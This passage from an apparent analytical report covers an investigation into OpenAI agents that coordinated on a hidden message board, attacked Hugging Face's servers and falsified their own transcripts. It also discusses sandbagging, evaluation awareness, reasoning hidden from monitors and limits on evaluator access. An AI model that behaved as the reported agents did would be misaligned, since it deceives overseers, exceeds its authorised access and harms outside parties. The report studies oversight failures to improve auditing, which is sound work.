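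The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. Important events fell outside those dates. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, and on July 19 agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

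The investigators could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, worth about $400,000.

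OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

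### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit, on July 30 and 31, the investigators had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and the full board of about 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The full board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

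OpenAI chose these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find agents that obviously took part in an attack, but it can miss agents whose earlier work led to it.

On the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators tested the collection by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched harder and traced six. With only 15 messages, both figures are very rough. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents it had overlooked, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly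 30%. The search for signs of intrusion had therefore missed most of even the agents' messages about the intrusion itself.

Before that visit, the investigators had proposed that OpenAI supply a much broader set of records. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing records because collecting more would take a lot of time. After the test, OpenAI assembled a larger collection and invited the investigators back.

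For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board. Some of these had been supplied earlier, and the combined set came to about 1,300 transcripts. The larger set changed or settled several earlier conclusions.

| Question | Before the third visit | After the third visit |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the relevant activity did the transcripts cover? | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |
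| Did the agents really coordinate? | They wrote "hold" and "veto" to one another, but it was unclear whether this had any effect | They often followed such messages, and hundreds worked on shared projects |
| Did each name on the board belong to one agent? | Uncertain; the investigators took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project | Usually; "PHASEONE" usually meant an agent that gave others hundreds of assignments |
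| Had agents falsified their own transcripts? | A scan for deception had not picked this up | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts |

Ajeya Cotra said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that before the third visit, the investigators could not tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was functional or "some sort of weird play-acting". To find out, they had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them, but most of those agents had been missing from the records.

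They found the falsified transcripts partly because they had more data and partly because they changed what they searched for. They noticed examples while following up the earlier scan for deception, then wrote a new scan specifically for falsification. In the formula for detection probability, the larger collection raised v, the chance that the evidence was visible, and the new scan raised s, the chance of noticing it.

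The report also corrected the first public account of the agents' motives. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had repeated OpenAI's description of the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

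### Tracing messages to measure coverage

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger collection. They randomly selected 100 messages that agents had posted between July 7 and 13, excluding files, and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent, or an agent whose automated script had sent the message, but not the action. In some of these cases, the transcript ended too early or a system restart had erased the relevant part. It could not find the author of the last message.

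The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity that week. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read "a bit over 90%" of the activity. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after finding the board, which fits the second figure.

One missing author in a sample of 100 gives 95% confidence that the collection covered the authors of at least about 95% of messages. Seven missing actions give the same confidence that it covered the actions for at least about 87%. The first estimate is therefore a little more optimistic than the sample alone supports, but both figures are far better than 30%.

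These percentages describe messages, not agents. An agent that posted 1,000 messages was 1,000 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted a single message, and an agent that only read the board could not appear. Hundreds of quiet agents could therefore be missing from the collection with little effect on the percentages. The search that produced the collection should have caught most of them, because it looked for any mention of the board, but the tracing test would not reveal it if the search had missed them.

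The test also provides no evidence about agents that communicated elsewhere. An earlier, less popular message board had started about five hours before the main one, and agents also exchanged files on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication within the package system. The investigators found this consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that little relevant communication took place on other platforms. But OpenAI had chosen most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so an agent that used only another channel would probably be missing.

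OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but they came from different systems. If the company had accidentally left out some transcripts, the test would have found messages without authors, as it did on the second visit. The test would not have exposed a developer that removed an agent's transcript along with its messages. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and it helped to show that its own first selection was inadequate. Still, an auditor would prefer to test such records against something the developer doesn't control. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers in its own analysis. Tracing a random sample of those back to the transcripts could have provided an independent check on the attack, though not on what the agents did inside OpenAI.

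The agents might also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to change messages earlier. They thought later changes were unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from July 19.

### Looking for falsified transcripts

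At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained some false records of what an agent ran or the result it got. The agents were testing ways to deceive the scorer they expected. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and for agents that had falsified many actions to achieve something, but found neither.

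They do not claim this proves the rest of the transcripts were accurate. They write, "we cannot rule out that we missed instances of this", because better falsification would be harder to spot. They add in a footnote that sufficiently ambitious tampering might "by design, not have been detectable from the transcript at all", so the null result is not evidence for or against tampering of that kind.

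The investigators had other reasons to doubt that the agents had tampered without leaving a trace. That would have been a large step up from small tests, and the investigators would have expected to see intermediate attempts. The agents also usually shared their discoveries, and the investigators saw no messages announcing such a success, although they did not search thoroughly.

The agents' chains of thought also provided evidence. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators could see an agent plan a falsification, then a result that did not fit the command, then the agent's conclusion that it had worked. A separate scan found no agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning. This is some evidence against a larger deception, since an agent preparing one would probably have written about it too. The evidence would be much weaker if the agents had kept such plans out of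 their reasoning.

The scan sometimes missed even easy cases, including the falsification by the agent that had started the message board, which the investigators found in other ways. They therefore expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%. The 96 cases are a minimum, and they do not show how often the scan would catch a subtle case.

Some agents also wanted to delete earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no attempt that had succeeded by July 13. But one method that agents considered would have erased the evidence of its own use, and the investigators acknowledge that they "would not necessarily have seen successful attempts". They were still fairly confident that none had succeeded, because the agents' messages described a long series of failures. They could not extend this conclusion to the following week, when agents gained much more access to OpenAI's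 systems.

### Null results from scans by an AI model

The transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, by Semafor's estimate. The investigators could not have read them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the work. They ran twelve scans over the full collection, each for a different kind of behaviour. In each scan, the model went through every section of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote a summary for the investigators. If the model overlooked something in the first step, the investigators were unlikely to see it.

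One of the most reassuring results was that the scans found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid detection by humans, although the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. The clearest signs were attempts to deceive Hugging Face, such as giving malicious code a harmless-looking description.

The first scan for this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If five of the 285 transcripts available at that stage had contained a clear example, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 43% chance of including one. The later scans covered every transcript but still relied on the model to recognise the examples. If it recognised 70% of clear examples and its mistakes were independent, it would have had a 0.2% chance of missing all five. But its mistakes may not have been independent, because a model that tends to classify one kind of deception as acceptable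 could miss every example of it.

The investigators saw signs of such a tendency. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the episode without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Another AI agent, asked to review the case, said that Sol might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. The investigators saw no evidence that either reviewer was lying. But the scan was supposed to find this kind of behaviour, and a model that plays it down will make deception look rarer and less serious than it was.

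The report cautions that the scans "cannot rule out" much stronger or clearer cases, particularly if there were only a few. OpenAI's researchers said their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but they had not finished.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made ordinary errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators could check only some of it. They did not have time to read much of the output from the final scan for evasion of automated security, and the report relies on examples from an earlier scan of the 285 transcripts. If findings from the final scan are missing from the report, that does not mean the scan found nothing.

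A more serious worry is that the model might have deliberately misled the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the transcripts it was reading were full of agents helping one another against instructions. The investigators write, "We were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any.

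The investigators could have run a positive control by inserting invented examples of deception into the transcripts. But if the model scanning them was protecting other agents, it might have reported the invented examples and left out real ones. Repeating the scans with another company's model would have reduced that risk, because that model would have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

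The investigators scanned for agents that warned a human about the cheating or the attack. The model flagged ten cases in which an agent at least considered doing so. Three to six of these were genuine, and none of those agents sent a warning. This null result is easier to trust than the others from the scans, because a scan is more likely to catch a visible action like sending a warning than a private intention to deceive.

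### Whether the terms were too narrow

Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too limited for such a serious incident. The investigators could not examine the July 19 takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which some critics considered more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. They also could not study why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI reports that the internal model was in training while agents had an earlier message board and unintended internet access. This may have taught the model to look for both, but the investigators had no access to the training data and had only one transcript from before July 7.

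OpenAI's report also says that on June 27, its security staff connected suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The investigators' agreed questions did not cover that decision. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

METR's standard for a full investigation was much higher. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside experts to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators could interview staff and eventually got most of the relevant transcripts. Without access to the main model, they could not test how the agents behaved in different circumstances, for example with the impossible tasks removed.

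Some answers are incomplete even within the agreed scope. One of the seven questions was what instructions the agents had received, and the investigators give only a summary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt and that the company did not respond to a question about it.

Critics also objected to calling the investigation independent when OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they say they stand by their conclusions.

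The investigators argue that the terms were worth accepting because outsiders can learn a great deal by coming in early, even with limited access. METR had said beforehand that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. This investigation appeared five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The investigators praised OpenAI for supplying over a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning while its own inquiry was still under way, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

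The strongest support for the investigators' view comes from their positive findings, the 96 falsified transcripts and the agents' joint projects, which would hold even if many other records were missing. The narrow terms weaken the null results more, because those depend on what the investigators could see.

However, the way the investigators obtained most of their evidence also supports the critics. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI chose to extend it twice, though the terms didn't require it to. If it had refused, the investigators would have had to publish an account based on about 285 transcripts, without the tracing test that showed how much was missing.

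## What a test of the finished model leaves out

Outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack on Hugging Face, but not the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. A pre-release test can miss a danger that lies outside the tested model, such as in an unreleased model or a training run. It can also miss a danger in the tested model if that model recognises the test and behaves well only during it.

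### What the evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol found

On June 26, 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR had access to the final version of the model and its raw chain of thought. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

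METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

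METR focused on capability, but it also commented on the model's aims. It knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI described that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often without much subtlety. METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour. It also said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test could not settle the matter, because that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

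Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo "did not find evidence" of a substantially greater risk of catastrophic scheming from GPT-5.6 Sol than from the comparison models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) lists the comparison models as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and some pre-release checkpoints, but gives no details of Apollo's access.

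Apollo's conclusion is relative to older models, so it is reassuring only to the extent that those models were safe. In April, Apollo Research had described GPT-5.5 in much the same way relative to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In March, it had called GPT-5.4's rates of deception and sabotage comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. If each model were slightly riskier than the last, the increases could add up without Apollo finding a substantial increase in any one report.

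The UK AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. When the institute gave the model a task in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In separate hacking tests, the model tried to cheat in 12% of attempts. On one impossible task, it used credentials that were not sensitive to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute.

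### What was happening inside OpenAI

OpenAI later disclosed what its other agents had been doing while the evaluators worked and published.

| Date in 2026 | What the public could read | What happened inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | | In a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | | Agents have found a way to the internet; around this time an internal team notices disallowed internet access and message-board activity |
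| June 26 | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator access to the system that supplies their software packages |
| July 8 | | Agents start a new message board, after OpenAI has rebuilt the package system |
| July 9 | The GPT-5.6 system card, with Apollo's findings | An agent gets past OpenAI's network controls |
| July 11 | | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
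| July 21 | OpenAI's announcement that its agents were involved | |

The first message boards appeared while OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. One of these, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, later became the main model in the attack. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the network, had both become more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of the cheating.

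Someone testing GPT-5.6 Sol through an API could not have seen any of this. Outside evaluators might never have received the unreleased model, because they usually test models that a company is about to sell. A company uses its models long before then, and the attack happened while OpenAI was running its own tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model either.

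### Whether the evaluators were wrong

The attack does not contradict the evaluators' main conclusions. It does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, and nobody has shown that the older models would have behaved better in the same conditions.

The evaluators had also seen small-scale versions of some of the behaviors behind the attack. METR reported record rates of cheating, and the institute saw the model turn to an outside service when it could not solve a task. Impossible tasks also mattered in July. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

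Testing many copies of the finished model on a shared server might have revealed more. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the message board, and OpenAI reports that one of them reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, but the tendency to join in was apparently present in a model that evaluators had tested. The published summaries of their tests describe no shared-server experiment. The other 95% of agents ran on a model that those tests did not include.

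METR's remark about a reassuring sign has held up less well. The incidents that OpenAI caught and passed on show that its monitoring sometimes worked. To estimate how often, METR would also have needed to know what the monitoring missed and what staff saw but did not act on. An internal team had noticed the message-board activity in May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI did not detect the agents' later activity until July 19, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, not of training runs, and had stated clearly that its test could not validate the monitoring, but it still took more reassurance from the incidents than they justified.

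Readers could easily conclude more from the findings than the evaluators did. The system card links to METR's report, but its summary omits METR's statements that it had focused on capability and that a pre-release test could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring. Apollo compared one model with its predecessors and did not claim that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to do anything drastic that month, though a reader might take its conclusion that way.

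### What earlier checkpoints can add

On September 29, 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo is right about the unreleased model, because there was no release version for outsiders to test.

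Testing an earlier checkpoint through an API might not have helped, though. In May the agents met through a shared package system, which an outsider prompting a May checkpoint would not have had, just as the auditor in the build-tool example does not have the build tool. Reading the training transcripts would have been much more useful, since the agents wrote openly about finding one another.

Before the attack, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had made the broader case that outsiders should test checkpoints from during training, inspect the training data and transcripts, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's main concern is a model that schemes competently. Such a model can pass a final test only if it chooses well when to scheme and evaluators cannot follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, it might scheme more clumsily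 or its reasoning might be easier to follow. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but thinks it is likely.

The Hugging Face agents do not support this part of the argument, because they made little effort to hide their reasoning. A more relevant study is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026, in which OpenAI tracked how often its o3 model reasoned about who might be grading or watching it. The study calls this metagaming. The table compares a checkpoint from late in the training meant to improve o3's capabilities with the version OpenAI released.

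| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

An auditor with only the released model would see almost no falsified logs and almost no metagaming in the first test, and might well investigate no further. An auditor who had also tested the earlier checkpoint would know that it falsified the log nearly every time, and would ask what had changed. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. They were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart, so the auditor couldn't determine which was right by testing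 the earlier checkpoint.

The developer's repairs can also make a final test less informative. If a model starts cheating during training, the developer may fix the faulty grader, return to an earlier checkpoint, or add training examples of better behaviour. Apollo Research accepts that each response may be reasonable, but warns that repeating them many times amounts to selecting for models that the developer's checks no longer flag. Passing the final test would then not distinguish a reformed model from one that has only stopped showing the warning signs.

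Apollo plans to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming during training, even with perfect access, or how much of this repeated correction is acceptable. An outside review of a training run could therefore also give false reassurance.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can undermine tests of capability as well as behaviour. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers in its reasoning and then deliberately failed the test. An auditor who saw only the score would have concluded that the model knew little chemistry.

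Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to measure how thinking it might be in a test affects its behaviour. Apollo Research reports that removing passages where the model considered this possibility raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the model has no such thoughts in ordinary use, an auditor who relied on the 13.2% figure would underestimate the rate there by nearly half.

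Evaluators have since measured awareness in newer models, using several different methods.

| Model | Evaluator | How often the model said it was in a test | Other evidence that it could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (a checkpoint) | Apollo | 43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | 16% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK institute | 3.2% in one test, 9% in another | |
| Claude Opus 4.6's predecessor | UK institute | 11% | Correctly identified tests 72% of the time |
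| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 2.3% | Correctly identified tests 80% of the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 0.8% | Internal signs in 6.5% of cases |

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the rates depend on the test as well as the model. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed up to May 2026.

Test awareness matters less if a model recognises only some tests. Suppose an auditor runs 300 trials and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of misbehaviour. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 16% of them, 252 trials still count and the bound rises only to 1.2%. If it recognises 80%, only 60 trials count and the bound is 5%. But the auditor may not know what share of tests the model recognises. The calculation also assumes that the model recognises trials at random.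 The trials that most tempt the model to misbehave may also look the most artificial, and then the trials that still count would be the least informative.

*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were being tested or in real use, and notes that researchers at Google DeepMind and LASR also found this. The post questions how far to trust this null result, because the automated detectors used in such work proved unreliable. People found some of the detectors' errors only by reading the transcripts.

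Apollo Research takes the opposite position, that evaluators with only black-box access must assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results. The o3 experiment shows that awareness can matter a great deal, but one older model is a weak basis for such a general rule. Recognising a test also does not always make a model behave well. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

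### What the chain of thought reveals

Access to a model's chain of thought lets auditors see some deception that its answers conceal. In 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol continued an act of sabotage in the UK institute's tests, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user. On machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, in its reasoning it described its methods as cheating, but in its summary it often played them down or omitted them. According to OpenAI, the institute also found that automated monitors were much less reliable when given only the model's actions.

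When an auditor reads a model's reasoning and finds no mention of a test, that is another null result. How strongly it suggests that the model is clean depends on how often the model would have mentioned a test it had recognised.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model can recognise tests and very rarely say so. If it recognises 80% of tests and says so in 2.3% of all cases, it discloses about 3% of the tests it recognises. By the formula for null results, silence then lowers the chance that it has recognised a given test from 80% to 79.5%. This is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about it otherwise. Still, the ability to identify tests rose between the two Claude models while the disclosure rate fell, so the disclosure rate alone would have been misleading.

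The same doubt applies to the drop from 43% for GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card says the newer model may be less aware of being tested, or its awareness may be less visible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this complicates METR's reassurance, which depended on the model misbehaving fairly openly. METR had also observed "substantial situational awareness" in the model.

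OpenAI has some evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol could hide its thoughts on purpose. It gave the model problems to solve and told it how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 5,000 tokens long, the model followed these instructions 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5, so deliberate control over long reasoning is still rare.

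A model can also leave something unsaid without trying to hide it. In one set of moral questions where the user suggested an answer, GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that the suggestion had influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned directly about the question, which made the user's influence harder for a monitor to detect. So low scores for deliberate control are poor evidence that a model writes down everything that affects its behaviour.

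Even when a model mentions a test, an auditor may not recognise the words. Researchers studying metagaming found that, during training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be grading it. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. The researchers spotted these terms only after extensive reading by hand, and a search for "test" and "evaluation" would have missed many of these references.

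Unequal access can also distort comparisons. The UK institute had the full chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the older models it used as baselines. This gave it more chances to notice a problem in the newer model, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that rely on the reasoning.

### Whether white-box methods help

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need to see and alter what happens inside a model. It argues that safety training can stop a model from expressing an aim without removing the aim, and that developers will find it harder to train signs of the aim out of the activations than out of the text. Apollo wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the activations, and any tool that a developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests.

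Anthropic has used such a tool to suppress the internal patterns it associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is the most direct sign that white-box access can expose behaviour an ordinary test would miss.

A case where suppression changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model's good behaviour may not depend on thinking it is being tested, or the tool may have suppressed the wrong pattern. Measurements of unspoken awareness also have no known correct answer to be checked against. Besides the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, Anthropic has reported 16% from a method that translates activations into text, and neither figure shows how much awareness its method missed.

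Other white-box experiments give reasons for caution. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on activations did much worse on unfamiliar lies, and in *AuditBench* a tool meant to make models more honest produced false confessions. Training a model against such detectors may teach it to avoid them, according to the o3 study. Its researchers are checking new detection methods on cases where the model openly mentions its grader, while such cases are still available. This is a sensible positive control, but a detector that works on those cases may still miss a model that is aware of its grader and doesn't mention it.

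Evaluators can also try to make the test harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI takes past conversations between users and an older model and has the new model write a new final reply. GPT-5.6 Sol showed very little metagaming in these simulations, and much more in some of OpenAI's artificial tests. The method depends on records of real use, which outside evaluators usually lack. *Blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage*, a personal essay on LessWrong, notes that third-party auditors have no access to the systems in which AI companies use their own models, so they have to guess what those systems look like or rely on rough substitutes.

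## What access evaluators are given, and on what terms

Developers hold the records of real use that outside evaluators lack, and they have several reasons for not sharing them.

### Why developers limit access

One worry is that someone could steal a model's weights. The thief could then run the model without paying to train it, and could train its safeguards away. Most evaluators never hold the weights, but more limited access can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out in their January study of external access that an evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal values into a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 values, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, even if there are 100,000 words. Someone who collects slightly more than 4,000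 complete sets of scores can therefore calculate the length of the list, which developers usually keep secret.

Evaluators who test safeguards learn how to get past them, and their notes would be useful to an attacker. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

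Privacy matters most for logs, because they can contain users' conversations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a UK government paper that lists privacy, commercial secrecy and a lack of established practice among the reasons evaluators struggle to get information.

Access also takes up staff time. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, often just before a release. A longer evaluation can delay the release, or the model may change so much during the evaluation that the evaluators test a version customers never receive.

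Charnock and colleagues also mention that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. This reason differs from the others because a developer that fully protected itself against bad news would defeat the purpose of the audit.

### Protecting secrets without hiding evidence

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies, and Google supported the project. They think developers restrict access partly because nobody has properly mapped the risks. Their report therefore sets six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

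- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
- defeat of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

For each risk they propose technical, procedural or contractual protections, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them.

Many of the protections are ordinary in other industries. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator opens, background checks, confidentiality agreements, and rooms where evaluators read documents under supervision. A developer can also let evaluators run white-box tests through an API, or on site, so that the weights never leave its servers.

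Other, more experimental methods would let the developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

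These protections affect a null result in different ways. Confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms limit what an evaluator can take away or reveal, but still let the evaluator examine everything relevant. The taskforce also recommends "least privilege" and "need-to-know", which limit what the evaluator sees and so lower v, the chance that evidence of a problem lies within view. In the build-tool example, the auditor would lose almost nothing if the developer protected its engineers' privacy by removing their names from the logs, but would lose the only direct evidence of tampering if the developer withheld the logs.

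The taskforce also wants everyone to use the same terms for levels of access, but its own report shows how hard that is. It adopts three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues but moves the raw chain of thought from the first level to the second. Whether an evaluator promised "level 1" access can read the model's reasoning therefore depends on which paper's definition the developer is using.

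### Europe's code and the three access levels

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers that sign it a way to meet this duty. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

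The Code is vaguer about access, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched each standard with an access level (AL). The table summarises what each level adds and what an evaluator would still miss.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it helps to find | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
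| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, raw chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a version that doesn't refuse | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, the developer's statements about its own tests | Obvious dangers and weak safeguards | Behaviour with a trigger nobody guesses |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also word probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also tool settings and a description of how the developer ran its tests | Rare answers, and abilities that safety training suppresses | Things the model represents but never writes; mistakes in the developer's tests |
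| AL3, "more innovative" | Also activations and more flexible fine-tuning | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests | Internal signs of hidden behaviour, and misleading test results | How the model behaves in the developer's daily work |

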